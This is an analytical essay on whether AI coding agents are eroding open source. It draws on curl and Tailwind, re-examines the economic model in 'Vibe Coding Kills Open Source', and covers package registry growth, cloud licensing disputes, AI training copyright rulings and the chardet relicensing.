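Danjou anticipates the objection that AI also contributes to open source, and many maintainers do welcome the help. Willison uses AI models to pick out the most useful pull requests he receives. He treats each pull request as a bug report with an example attached, so he can merge the code or write his own fix.

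curl has an even better example. Engineers at the security company Aisle pointed its AI tools at curl's code for about a year. Their work led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found, and Aisle employees also contributed several dozen changes to the code. Stenberg says the project has had "nothing but positive experiences" with them.

Danjou says he hasn't written a line of code by hand since January 2026. He generates code with AI for his own projects and checks it himself, but he objects to people who send unreviewed code to someone else's project and don't intend to stay. He doesn't think AI's help can replace a person who cared about the code, because engagement "was never about the pull requests".

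Some maintainers' experiences support this reply. Tim Schilling, writing about Django, called it demoralising for a reviewer "to communicate with a facade of a human". Armin Ronacher, another Python programmer, complained that people give a real problem to an AI and submit the confident but muddled report it produces. He would rather read what they did, what they expected and what happened instead.

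curl's July break supports Danjou only in part. Its maintainers were receiving more accurate reports than ever and enjoying the work less, so useful contributions clearly weren't enough to keep them happy. But they recovered by hearing from fewer people for a month. Danjou's essay worries about maintainers who hear from nobody, and at curl the immediate danger was exhaustion.

Aisle also shows that people who contribute through AI may care about a project and read its code closely. Danjou's distinction works better if it separates people who take responsibility for what they send from people who don't, and he comes close to saying this in his companion post.

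### Whether newcomers become maintainers

Projects need some of their newcomers to stay and eventually take over. Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation, whose post Willison discusses, calls this "contributor poker" because a project bets on the person rather than on their first pull request. Zig's maintainers help people finish imperfect work even when doing it themselves would be quicker. Cro argues that reviewing code written by a language model doesn't produce a more capable contributor.

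Agents could also help people get started. Fang and colleagues surveyed developers who had used AI on open source projects. Respondents generally thought it made contributing easier, but they found other people's AI-generated code harder to maintain than their own. Only 25 people answered, 4.2% of those who received the survey.

No published study seems to have tracked how many newcomers who use agents become maintainers. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) leaves the question open but warns that agents could take over the simple tasks that projects set aside for beginners. Organisers of unitaryHACK, an event where people contribute to quantum software, already report that unchecked AI-written submissions have taken maintainers' time away from mentoring.

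Most newcomers to open source leave after a single contribution. *Same Project, Different Start* (2026) compared 2,001 people who joined projects through organised events with 2,001 who arrived by themselves. In the event group, 12.1% became core contributors, a higher share than in the other group. People who contributed steadily during their first 12 weeks stayed for a median of 13 months, compared with eight for those who did most of their work at the start. AI agents make it easy to submit many pull requests early on, which might lead to more short stays, but the study didn't test this.

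New people are still contributing to curl. Its 8.22.0 release, after 70 days of work, had 85 contributors, 55 of them new, and 43 code authors, 29 of them new. Stenberg doesn't say how many of the newcomers used AI agents or contributed again. He has no succession plan and expects others to use the project's documentation to carry on if he can't, so curl will eventually need some of its newcomers to stay.

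## The economic model behind the essay

Tailwind and curl are two well-known projects, and their troubles cover only a few years. Danjou's claim that open source as a whole will shrink relies on *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, a paper that four economists released in January 2026. The Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, reissued it in February as a discussion paper with the same abstract. Learner's account of experiments with six coding models suggests that the paper has been expanded since.

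The January version is built on a theoretical model, a set of equations in which programmers and users do whatever benefits them most. The model shows what would follow from certain assumptions, so it can't establish that open source is declining. Some of those assumptions matter much more than others.

### How the model works

A programmer decides whether to put in the work of building a package without knowing how good it will be. Once it exists, the programmer can see its quality. Most projects turn out mediocre, and a few are excellent. Releasing the package takes some further work, so the programmer shares it if the reward from its users will justify that work and otherwise keeps the code private.

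In the model, a programmer's reward is the number of users multiplied by the reward per user, π, which includes reputation and job opportunities as well as money. Programmers keep starting projects until the average reward just covers the cost, so a newcomer can expect only to break even.

Users first pick a package, and better packages attract more of them. They then either use it directly, which means reading its documentation and visiting its website, or have an AI use it for them. The share who go through AI is v.

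Each new package also makes the next one a little easier to build, because a programmer with good libraries has less to write. This is close to the cycle that Danjou credits with 30 years of growth.

In the model, programmers build too few packages even without AI. The economists put development costs at about 0.1% of what the software is worth to its users, but programmers collect only a small part of that value. As a result, some packages that would be well worth having don't get built because they wouldn't pay programmers enough.

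AI then pulls in two directions. It makes packages easier to use, which lowers the cost of building new software, and it moves users away from direct contact, which lowers the reward. The economists call the second effect demand diversion. Its strength relative to the first depends on these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example | Where the value comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
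| v | Share of users who go through AI | 0.7 | Chosen as an illustration |
| β | Weight of existing software, as opposed to labour, in making new software | 1/3 | Studies of what companies get from software and from staff |
| σ | How readily users switch to a better package | 1.5 | A study of how the choice of games affected sales of video game consoles |
| γ | How rare very good projects are (higher means rarer) | 3 | The distribution of stars on GitHub |
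| θ | How readily users switch between direct use and AI | 3 | Experiments in which AI raised programmers' productivity by 26% to 56% |

With these values, a package twice as good as another attracts about 2.8 times as many users, and one project in eight is at least twice as good as the worst. If existing software becomes 10% more valuable, new software costs about 3% less to make. For 70% of users to choose AI, using a package through AI has to be about a third more productive than using it directly.

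### The short run and the long run

The economists define the short run as a period when developers have adopted AI but users haven't. Building software gets cheaper, and the reward per user stays the same because users still read the documentation. More programmers start projects, but the number of shared packages doesn't change, because the extra projects compete for the same users and only the better ones are worth releasing.

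In the long run, users also switch to AI. The economists assume that the average reward per user becomes π = π̄(1 − v), where π̄ is the reward before AI and v is the share of users who use the package through AI. Under this assumption, those users bring the maintainer nothing, so the average reward falls in proportion with the share of direct users.

They illustrate part of their argument with v = 0.7. Putting that value into their formulas gives the following results, as percentages of the level before AI:

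| | Short run | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward per user | 100% | 30% |
| Projects started | 116% | 26% |
| Packages shared | 100% | 30% |
| Average quality of shared packages | 105% | 95% |
| User welfare | 105% | 64% |

User welfare is the value that users get from the software available to them. In the long run, AI makes each package about 49% more valuable to use, but the loss of variety alone would cut welfare to 45% of its old level, and quality drops by 5%. Together, these changes reduce welfare to about 64% of its old level (1.49 × 0.45 × 0.95 ≈ 0.64).

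Losing 70% of the reward would by itself cut the number of projects started to 30% of its pre-AI level. Development also ends up about 16% more expensive than before AI, because programmers have so many fewer packages to build on, and this lowers the number of projects to 26%.

Average quality hardly changes. But programmers learn how good a project is only after building it, so if they start 74% fewer projects, they also produce 74% fewer outstanding ones. 404 Media raises this worry in the subheading of *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue*, asking who will produce the next Linux if maintainers of small projects give up.

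"Kills" is still a strong word for what happens at v = 0.7, since nearly a third of the packages survive. In the model, open source disappears completely only as v approaches 1.

### How much reward maintainers can afford to lose

Since AI lowers costs, maintainers could accept somewhat smaller rewards without starting fewer projects. The economists calculate that at v = 0.7, AI makes existing packages about 49% more valuable to a developer. But existing software has a weight of only one third in making new software, so costs fall by just 12%. That is enough to offset a fall of about 11% in the reward per user, but under the rule π = π̄(1 − v), the reward falls by 70%.

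If all the reward depends on use, AI-mediated users have to bring maintainers at least 84% of what direct users bring. The average reward is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.84, or about 89% of the old reward. If AI-mediated users bring nothing, 84% of the reward has to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as company licences and foundation grants. The economists think such funding currently falls well short in many parts of open source, and propose that AI companies share revenue with maintainers.

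The 84% depends somewhat on the other values. It rises to 88% if θ is 4, which the economists also consider plausible, and falls to 72% if β is 2/3, which they treat as an upper limit.

This bound is the point below which programmers start fewer projects than they did before AI, not the point below which open source stops working. By the same equations, users' welfare at that point would be more than 40% higher than before AI, even though the number of shared packages would be 11% lower.

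The reward can fall much further before users are worse off. At v = 0.7, welfare stays at or above its old level as long as the reward per user is at least 55% of what it was, which requires AI-mediated users to bring only about 35% of what direct users bring. The economists' conclusion gives a related threshold for quality, which starts to decline if AI-mediated users bring less than half as much as direct users. These lower figures are probably more relevant than the 84% to someone who cares whether people have good software to use.

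### Where the essay and the paper differ

Danjou reports the paper's long-run result correctly, but he describes the short run differently. In his account, the cost saving outweighs diversion in the short run, while the paper's short run includes the cost saving but no diversion.

The difference matters because in the model, the good force never outweighs the bad one once users start switching. If 10% of users go through AI and bring nothing, the number of projects started falls to about 89% of its original level, and it keeps falling from there. Danjou's sequence needs something the model lacks, such as a delay before maintainers respond to the lost reward. Such a delay is plausible. Wathan spent two years trying to reverse Tailwind's decline before he cut staff, and a volunteer might take even longer to notice that fewer people were writing in.

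Danjou's version may also be closer to how programmers work. Someone who asks an agent to build an app lowers their development costs and skips the documentation of a dozen libraries at the same time. The economists write that the "user" in their model is often a programmer putting together a one-off tool. There was probably no period when developers used AI widely but still engaged with the projects they relied on as directly as before.

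Danjou sums up the economists' bound as "pay roughly what they pay now". "Roughly" is fair for 84%, but "pay" is less accurate, because most direct users of open source pay nothing and π includes the reputation and job offers that come from being noticed. The bound requires AI-mediated users to be worth nearly as much to maintainers as direct users, whether in money or otherwise. It applies only if the aim is to keep programmers starting as many projects as before.

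The model supports Danjou's argument that lost engagement means lost reward, and that lost reward leads to less sharing. He needs other evidence for his claims about maintainer burnout and users generating private substitutes for libraries, because the model includes neither. In the model, a developer builds a package once, releases it or doesn't, and has no further work to do, while AI only helps users work with packages that already exist.

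The model includes his reverse cycle, but the effect is weaker than the essay implies. In the example, the initial loss of reward reduces projects started to 30%, and the spiral that follows, in which having fewer packages raises the cost of building, removes only another four percentage points.

### How much depends on the reward rule

The number of shared packages in the model is proportional to the reward per user. The economists assume that this reward falls to 1 − v of its original level, so the number of packages falls by the same proportion, whatever the values of β, σ, γ and θ. The most alarming result therefore largely restates the assumption that AI-mediated users are worth nothing to maintainers.

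Critics of the paper have focused on this assumption. The blog post *Will “Vibe Coding” Kill Open Source?* calls it shaky and doubts that many projects depend on contact with their users to survive. *fueling open source with vibes and money* accepts that Tailwind "dramatically proved" the paper right about one kind of business, but argues that vibe coding kills open source only if open source means that kind of business. On this view, Tailwind Labs subsidised a project that was always separate from the company. The component business has since closed while the framework has kept its maintainers, which fits the distinction well.

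The economists' partial answer is that the reward includes more than sales, so a volunteer who publishes code to get noticed also loses something when an agent chooses which code to use. But if π covers all of these rewards, it can't plausibly fall to zero for every AI-mediated user, as the strict rule requires. An employer can admire an applicant's code however other people use it, and a company that depends on a library may pay its maintainer even if the company's programmers work entirely through agents.

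The model also has a fixed number of users, who only change how they use packages. AI has probably brought many new users to open source, including people who couldn't have used a library without it. Even if these new users bring maintainers nothing, they don't reduce what maintainers already get.

Allowing for growth in users could matter a lot in Tailwind's case. By Wathan's figures, its popularity roughly tripled while documentation traffic fell by 40%, so visits relative to popularity fell by about 80%. A model with a fixed number of users would count all of that as lost engagement, even though total visits fell by only 40%. Growth in users doesn't save every project, though, since Tailwind still lost most of its revenue.

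The value of v is also unclear. To show rapid adoption, the economists cite a study in which AI wrote 29% of new Python functions and a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code. Neither figure measures the share of a library's users who have stopped dealing with it directly, since a programmer can accept code from an AI and still look up the documentation or report a bug.

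### How easily users switch

The other values don't affect the number of shared packages, but they determine how much users lose. The most important comparison is between θ and σ. The economists assume θ is larger, meaning users switch more easily between two ways of using one package than between two packages. If θ equalled σ, users in the long run would be as well off as before AI. If σ were larger, AI would make them better off despite the loss of packages.

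The assumption is reasonable for an experienced programmer, who gets the same library either way, but less so for someone who can't program and couldn't realistically use the library directly. The economists also give two possible explanations for rapid adoption. People may switch because AI and direct use are nearly interchangeable, in which case they gain little and open source shrinks quickly. Or they may switch because AI is much more productive, in which case the gains offset more of the damage. The experiments behind θ tested AI assistants up to 2025, and agents have improved a lot since, so the second explanation has probably become more plausible.

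The value of σ is a bigger problem. The economists found no direct estimate for open source, so they borrowed 1.5 from a study of American video game consoles between 1994 and 2002. They think packages are harder to substitute than games, which would make 1.5 an upper limit and the true losses larger. That seems right for databases and operating systems but wrong for small utilities, where a programmer can often choose among several libraries that do nearly the same job, and losing half of them would do little harm.

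The table shows the long-run results recalculated at v = 0.7, with one assumption changed at a time. Raising σ also requires raising γ, because GitHub star data fix their ratio at about two.

| Change to the example | Packages shared | Welfare per user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 64% |
| β = 2/3, so software matters more in making software | 30% | 60% |
| θ = 4, so AI and direct use are closer substitutes | 30% | 57% |
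| θ = 2, so they are less close | 30% | 80% |
| σ = 2.5 and γ = 5, so packages are closer substitutes | 30% | 92% |
| Twice as many users in total | 60% | 107% |
| Half of the reward doesn't depend on how people use the package | 65% | 114% |

Changing β, θ or σ within this range affects how much users lose in the long run, but they still lose. In the last two rows, adding users or letting maintainers keep half of their reward leaves users better off than before AI, but there are still at least a third fewer packages in both cases. So the economists' more moderate claim, that AI-mediated use reduces sharing, holds up better than the claim that it makes people worse off.

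### Motives and companies outside the model

Danjou says the economists acknowledge leaving out people who write code because they want to, but the January version's list of limitations doesn't include such motives. In the model, programmers share code only if the reward from users covers the cost of releasing it, so nobody publishes just for fun.

*The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) divides people who publish code into three groups: those who want to build a company or a product, those who want to look like contributors, and those who want to make other developers' lives easier "and expect nothing back". The essay was published in October and isn't a reply to the paper. The paper's model describes the first group well. It also covers the second group, as long as they need users to see them, but it doesn't cover the third.

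The surveys of contributors suggest that this omission is serious, since most of the common reasons for continuing, such as fun and personal need, don't depend on hearing from users. If such motives make up even 35% of what maintainers get out of their work, users are no worse off at v = 0.7 under the same equations.

That percentage shouldn't carry much weight, since nobody knows how to convert fun into a share of a maintainer's reward. Danjou draws the opposite conclusion from the omission. He thinks the economists understate the danger, because people who write code out of pride also lose recognition. This objection is weaker than it looks, since π already includes reputation. The strict rule sets the value of an AI-mediated user to zero, so counting the pride such a user fails to provide can't lower it.

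The economists acknowledge several other gaps. They leave out companies that sell the same software to many clients through licences or subscriptions. These companies can charge for access regardless of how people use the product. The economists cite an estimate that large enterprises accounted for more than 69% of spending on open source services in 2022, which suggests that the omitted sector is large but doesn't show how much of the money reaches maintainers.

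Packages in the model differ only in quality. The economists note that in reality some are infrastructure that thousands of programs depend on but few people visit, while others are applications with a visible user base. A compression library buried inside other software had much less engagement to lose than a framework with a popular website. The economists expect that AI could produce winners and losers among packages even if users lose overall.

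Among the remaining limitations, the economists think that large teams soften the effect only slightly and that network effects, which they left out, could speed up the decline. Despite the paper's title, they write that they intend it as a call to action, not "a doom prophecy".

The model also treats the cost of releasing a package as fixed, although AI probably changes it. An agent can write the instructions and upload the files, which lowers the cost, but handling floods of pull requests and security reports after release raises it. In the model, halving this cost doubles the number of shared packages, so a large enough reduction could offset the drop in packages caused by lost engagement.

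The January version incorrectly states that a higher cost of sharing leads programmers to start more projects. The formula beside that statement gives the opposite result whenever γ is larger than σ, as the economists assume throughout. With the example's values, a 10% higher cost reduces the number of shared packages by about 9% and the number of projects started by about 1%. The error doesn't affect the main results, but correcting it means that the burden on maintainers of projects like curl, if it discourages others from publishing, would add to the decline instead of offsetting part of it.

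### New packages since coding agents arrived

Programmers are sharing more packages, whereas they should be sharing fewer if the long-run result were already coming true. *The Customer Is the Builder*, an October 2026 study from the University of Utah, counts the new packages published each month on four public registries. It treats February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its agent Claude Code, as the start of the coding-agent period.

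After that date, the number of new packages grew by 23% a year on PyPI and by 123% on crates.io, the registry for the Rust language. Python has roughly returned to its old rate of growth, which was 26% a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and only 1% a year from then until agents arrived. Rust is growing much faster than it did in those two periods, when its rates were 39% and 19%.

The researchers also fitted trends to each registry, after removing some of the packages that people upload once and abandon. On PyPI, for example, they included a project only if it had a second release within 90 days. The table gives the change in the yearly growth rate at each date, in log points, which are close to percentage points when the change is small. The last column gives the range of results from moving the second date by up to six months either way.

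| Registry | After ChatGPT | After February 2025 | Range with other dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyPI (Python) | -15.5 | +17.9 | +12.6 to +25.6 |
| crates.io (Rust) | -19.3 | +119.6 | +82.0 to +177.6 |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | +10.4 | +84.9 | +66.1 to +92.3 |
| Packagist (PHP) | -5.8 | +55.1 | +44.6 to +73.1 |

Growth picked up on all four registries, whichever date the researchers chose. Ruby is the most surprising case, because before ChatGPT the number of new Ruby packages had been falling by about 15% a year.

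The cause of the growth is less certain. The date that best fits the PyPI data is August 2024, six months before the Claude Code preview, while for Rust and PHP it is August 2025. The researchers warn that spam, changes in registry rules and a changing population of developers could have affected the counts. Hiring, interest rates and American tax rules for software development also changed during these years. Still, agents are the most natural explanation for a rise across four languages at about the same time.

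The slowdown between ChatGPT and the first agents is arguably better evidence for the economists' model than anything since. Chatbots were already answering questions that used to bring people to documentation and forums, but they were much less useful for building whole packages. That combination should reduce sharing, and growth did slow on three of the four registries. But demand for programmers also fell sharply over this period, so the slowdown may have had little to do with lost engagement. The study cites an index of American job postings for software developers that dropped from 234 in February 2022 to 143 when ChatGPT came out and 78 in autumn 2026.

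The growth since 2025 is compatible with the long-run result, because the model compares open source before AI with open source after users have switched and programmers have fully adjusted, and it gives no date for the second state. Many people who publish a package today may not yet know how little they will hear from its users.

In the model's short run, programmers start more projects but share the same number of packages. If the economists mean publishing when they refer to sharing, the surge in published packages doesn't fit this result either.

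The mismatch may arise because AI has made releasing a package much easier, which the economists didn't allow for. Or many of the new packages may have no users and belong with the projects that count as unshared in the model. The economists lean towards the second explanation. They predict a growing mass of code that isn't worth distributing, and compare it to AI-generated projects that people publish although nobody uses them.

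Counts of new packages can't show which of these explanations is right. They measure how many packages people add, while the model is about how many worthwhile packages are available. Old packages also stay on a registry after their maintainers leave, and even the stricter PyPI count only requires a project to survive its first few weeks. *The Customer Is the Builder* cites the economists' prediction as a reason to measure continued use and maintenance as well as new projects.

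Its own evidence on that question is thin. In a small sample of open source alternatives to commercial products, projects from before ChatGPT had a median of 167 contributors, while newer ones had a median of four. The older projects have had years longer to attract people, so the gap could close. The study also describes an exception, the Craft suite, a set of 12 open source programs meant to replace products such as Photoshop and Excel. AI tools are credited with at least 61% of the suite's code changes, and in its first 12 days 2,075 outsiders filed issues and 876 opened pull requests. Projects written largely by agents can evidently still attract many outside participants, at least when they are new and famous.

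A better test of the model would track packages that other programs depend on and count how many still get regular releases two or three years after their users switched to agents. If that number holds steady while most use goes through AI, the rule that AI-mediated users are worth nothing will be very hard to defend. If it falls while new packages continue to appear in large numbers, the registries' growth will have hidden the decline that the economists predicted.

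## AI use compared with cloud companies' use of open source

In his essay, Danjou writes that open source is dying "because AI lets people extract all the value without returning any of it". His complaint matches the economists' strictest assumption, that people who use open source through AI give maintainers nothing. He thinks this use of AI is worse than the "AWS problem", an older dispute over cloud companies that sold open source products as hosted services. AWS is Amazon Web Services, the largest of those companies.

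Taken literally, "without returning any" is wrong, because Aisle's AI-assisted work on curl and Google's sponsorship of Tailwind both gave something back. In his follow-up, Danjou himself says that companies are publishing more code than ever, though he sees this as business strategy. It is more plausible that many maintainers get less back from AI-mediated use than from direct use, and that they can do less about it than they could about the cloud companies.

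### The cloud dispute

Elastic gave away the code for its search engine, Elasticsearch, and earned money from hosting and extra features. Its permissive licence let anyone else sell hosting too, and Amazon began to do so in 2015. In a talk reported in *The exploitation paradox in open source* (Brockmeier, 2026), Richard Fontana, an IBM lawyer who specialises in open source licences, said cloud providers can often run such services better than the startups that built the products.

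Ordinary copyleft didn't help, because it requires sharing source code only when someone distributes a copy of the program. Customers of a hosted service use the program over the internet and never receive a copy. The Affero General Public License (AGPL) tries to close this gap by requiring a company that modifies a program and lets people use it over a network to offer them the modified source code.

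Several companies gave up open source licences to get stronger protection. Some chose the Server Side Public License (SSPL), under which anyone who sells the program as a service must publish almost all the other code that runs the service. HashiCorp chose the Business Source License (BUSL), which restricts commercial use for some years and then turns into an open source licence. HashiCorp's version allows most business use but forbids hosting the product in competition with the company.

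| Company and product | Licence change | Response | Later developments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elastic (Elasticsearch) | January 2021: from a permissive licence to a choice of the SSPL or Elastic's own licence | Amazon launched OpenSearch, based on the last open source version | August 2024: Elastic added the AGPL as an option |
| HashiCorp (Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers) | August 2023: from a weak copyleft licence to the BUSL | Other companies and developers launched OpenTofu | February 2025: IBM completed its purchase of HashiCorp and kept the BUSL |
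| Redis (a fast database) | March 2024: from a permissive licence to a choice of the SSPL or Redis's own licence | Amazon, Google, Oracle and others backed a new version, Valkey | May 2025: Redis added the AGPL as an option |

These changes kept competitors from freely selling new versions. But the companies couldn't withdraw the licences on old versions, so in all three cases competitors continued developing the last open version. Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, still considered the change a success, because Amazon had committed to its own product and customers had mostly stopped confusing it with Elastic's. Danjou's summary mentions Elastic's return to open source but not Redis's.

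As a useful side effect of the disputes, Amazon and other cloud companies now pay engineers to maintain OpenSearch and Valkey. That work gives something back to open source, though not to the companies that complained.

Most maintainers never had these options. Fontana notes that to sell a proprietary version of copyleft code, a company needs special rights over everyone's contributions, which it gets by having contributors sign agreements. A volunteer with dozens of past contributors usually has no such agreements, and no hosting business to protect. Danjou is right that "you could fight it", but this was mainly true for companies with lawyers and a product.

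### Who takes what from open source

With AI, Danjou argues, there is nobody to fight. A developer asks Claude a question, gets working code and ships it without learning whose work it draws on. "It's not theft. It's evaporation", he writes. He describes value flowing into training data, autocomplete suggestions and vibe-coded projects, which runs together three different acts:

- An AI company trains a model on a library's code.
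- A user's agent installs the library.
- A model writes code that does the library's job, and the user never installs it.

Danjou's contrast with the cloud companies doesn't apply equally to all three. The companies that train the leading models are as easy to identify as Amazon. A maintainer could write to Anthropic or OpenAI, but would have almost no bargaining power, because a single library is a tiny part of the training data.

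Users who install libraries have always been spread across the world, and nobody who downloaded a Python package in 2015 had to tell its author. This anonymity differs most from the past when a model writes a substitute for a library, because the resulting program may contain no record of the library.

### Training a model on code

A licence gives people permission to do things that copyright would otherwise forbid. If the law already allows an AI company to train on published code, the author can't use copyright to enforce the licence's conditions on that training. In the United States, whether training is allowed depends on fair use, which permits some copying without permission. Courts consider factors including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

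The first American appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training decided against the AI company, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search engine on thousands of Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw and sells a competing search service. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit rejected Ross's fair use defence and held that copyright protects the headnotes. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the finding that the headnotes are protected.

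The ruling may not carry over to coding models, because Ross's search engine found existing court opinions and didn't write anything new. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, although lawyers expect people to test its reasoning in such cases soon. A federal judge in California reached the opposite conclusion about a generative model, holding that Meta's training on authors' books was fair use. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that 13 authors have asked for permission to appeal, pointing to the conflicting rulings.

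Neither case was about software. The main software case, *Doe v. GitHub*, has so far not addressed the question of training. Programmers who had published open source code on GitHub sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, which were trained on millions of projects on the site. They relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing information such as an author's name or licence terms from a copyrighted work. Their complaint included examples of Copilot reproducing their code almost word for word without this information.

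On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled against the programmers on this claim. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, Judge Miller (2026) wrote for the court that the tools don't remove the information from an existing copy but "create new works that never contained that information". The court refused to consider the programmers' separate argument about training because they had forfeited it.

The ruling left open whether AI training is legal, so CCIA, a technology industry association that filed a brief supporting GitHub, overstated it by announcing that the court "saves AI Training". CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) does acknowledge that AI-generated code can still infringe copyright, and that a close resemblance can be evidence that someone removed the author's details. The programmers also still have two claims for breach of contract. A ruling on those could show whether an open source licence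 binds an AI company as a contract, even where copyright law doesn't help the author.

The decision bears on Danjou's complaint that models never credit the programmer. Miller notes that attribution is one of the most common conditions in open source licences. After this ruling, programmers in the Ninth Circuit can't rely on section 1202(b) merely because a model produces code that resembles theirs and lacks their name. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the ruling a win for internet users and programmers, though the losing plaintiffs were also programmers.

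A 2019 European Union directive lets companies copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not expressly reserved that right. A notice against training may therefore have more legal effect there than in the United States.

### Installing a library and rewriting it

The law on installing a library is much more settled. An agent that installs a package gets the same files under the same licence as a person would, and anyone who passes the code on has the same duties in either case. A company that only runs the code on its own computers usually has no such duties.

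The author's name normally comes with the package, and the program's list of dependencies names the library, so a company can fairly easily find out whose work it relies on. Danjou's "nobody involved ever knows your name" is true of people who never look, but they could look, whereas model-written code has no such record to check.

It is harder to judge whether rewriting a library is legal. Copyright protects how a programmer wrote the code, but not what the code does. Companies that want to imitate a program without infringing its copyright therefore use a "clean room", in which one team describes what the program does and another team that has never seen the code writes a new version. Willison says coding agents can do a version of this in hours.

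The best-known test so far is chardet, a Python library that detects which character set a text uses. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence for libraries. Chardet couldn't join Python's standard library, which doesn't accept LGPL code. On 2 March 2026 Dan Blanchard, who had maintained chardet for over a decade, released version 7.0.0. He had rewritten it with Claude, made it much faster, and put it under the permissive MIT licence.

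Pilgrim, who had left public life online in 2011, returned within days to object. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes him as saying that the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the old code and that "a fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights. Blanchard replied that he had started with an empty project and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code. A comparison tool measured less than 1.3% structural similarity between the new code and any earlier version.

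That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into another programming language would also share little text with the original, yet most people would still call it a derived work. Claude had almost certainly seen chardet in training, and Willison noticed that Claude also read some of the old code during the rewrite.

Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, nevertheless saw no basis for requiring the new version to use that licence. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, he said nobody had identified any protected material that survived from the earlier versions. Meeker, also a licensing lawyer, thinks this is probably right. In *The Chardet Controversy*, she calls Blanchard's effort one of the more conscientious she has seen, but says reusing the name chardet may have been a misstep because it could confuse users about which version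 they have.

If Fontana and Meeker are right, copyleft authors have more to lose from rewriting than authors who use permissive licences. They lose the requirement that others share improvements, which is often why they chose the licence, whereas the author of an MIT-licensed library loses only a copyright notice. Corbet thinks many more people will try such rewrites if this one stands. Meeker agrees that copyleft is in trouble, but thinks it has been declining slowly for a long time and that rewriting a program solely to escape its licence usually costs more than complying.

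Chardet is also an awkward example of value leaving open source, because its long-time maintainer rewrote it himself and published the result for anyone to use.

### Whether copying takes anything from the author

A common objection to the word "extract" is that copying a library doesn't use it up, since its author still has it. An author who chose the MIT licence also explicitly allowed people to use, change and sell the code without paying, and could have chosen other terms if they wanted more in return. Danjou, who doesn't call AI use theft, accepts much of this.

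The usual reply is that maintainers lose the income and attention that copying used to bring them. The blogger joefg understood both sides in *The Clanking Social Contract*, written soon after the Tailwind layoffs and before Danjou's essay. joefg found it "slightly tasteless" for models to take the documentation without preserving the advertising for the paid version. Tailwind's licence never required anyone to visit the website where that advertising appeared.

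The objection therefore addresses whether users had permission, but not whether maintainers will keep working. The reply is also incomplete, because a business can lose income to a competitor that took nothing from it. Free component sets such as daisyUI probably cost Tailwind Labs sales, and few people would call that extraction. AI is different because a model may have learned from the work it replaces, so the complaint is much stronger about training than about an agent that only installs a library.

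The trial judge in the Ross case accepted an argument of this kind. According to Ballard Spahr (2025), the judge found that Ross had harmed both the market for legal research and a potential market for AI training data, and that it didn't matter whether Thomson Reuters had used its own data for training. A maintainer could similarly argue that an AI company should have paid for the code. But a market for training licences can only exist if companies need licences, which is the point in dispute. Maintainers who license their code permissively to everyone for free would also struggle to show that they lost a fee. Tailwind Labs would have a better case over its paid components, if models were trained on them, than over its free framework.

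The argument that authors consented also has a limit. jmmv, the programmer who no longer wants to publish code made with agents, observes that adapting someone else's project used to take a lot of effort. Authors who chose a permissive licence knew that others might exploit their code, but few people had the time to do it well. Agents reduce that effort, so the same licence is now much more generous in practice.

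### Licences aimed at AI

Danjou's follow-up lists three kinds of licence that maintainers might use to fight back, and jmmv considers the AGPL. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source rules out licences that exclude particular people or uses, so only the AGPL counts as open source.

| Licence | What it restricts | Open source? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PolyForm Shield | Using the code to compete with its owner's products | No |
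| Responsible AI License (RAIL) | Uses that the licence lists as harmful | No |
| Clause against training | Using the code to train AI models | No |
| AGPL | Offering a modified version over a network without sharing its source | Yes |

PolyForm Shield suits the cloud dispute, where a company can name the competitor it wants to stop. It doesn't address users whose agents install a library and never read the documentation. RAIL is an even poorer fit because it aims to prevent harmful uses of AI, so a harmless user can comply with it and still give the maintainer nothing.

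Clauses against training address Danjou's complaint more directly. Fontana says they would clearly violate the open source definition and might not work anyway, because licences are "very brittle tools". If American courts decide that training on code is fair use, an author can't use copyright to enforce the clause and would have to rely on contract law. If they decide that training needs permission, the clause could matter, but only for versions published under it. AI companies already have the older versions, and the author would still have to prove that a company had trained on the new code.

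With such a clause, the author would also lose users, including some of those most likely to report bugs and send patches, in return for a doubtful right against AI companies. Debian, where Danjou began his career, keeps software with restrictions like this out of its main collection, and many companies allow only approved open source licences. Keeping the source code private, as Randogoth proposes, would protect it from training more reliably, but would also prevent outsiders from studying or improving it.

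The AGPL avoids that choice, which is why jmmv is reconsidering it after years of preferring permissive licences. He worries that someone will use agents to turn a project into a commercial rival, add features faster than the original maintainer can, and draw away the project's users. Under the AGPL, the rival would at least have to share its changes.

But jmmv doubts this would be enough. A rival could publish everything and still leave the original maintainer with more AI-written code than one person could review. He also considers keeping a project's tests private, because agents rely on tests to check their work, but thinks this would be inconvenient and against the spirit of free software. Fontana calls the AGPL well-intended but questions its design, even for its original purpose. He notes that businesses often use it to sell exceptions to customers who don't want to share their code.

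The AGPL also doesn't require a company to share the source of an independent program it has written to do the same job. The chardet rewrite suggests that writing such a program takes much less work with agents. An author who adopts the AGPL because agents make code easy to modify may therefore find that companies can also use agents to avoid the licence.

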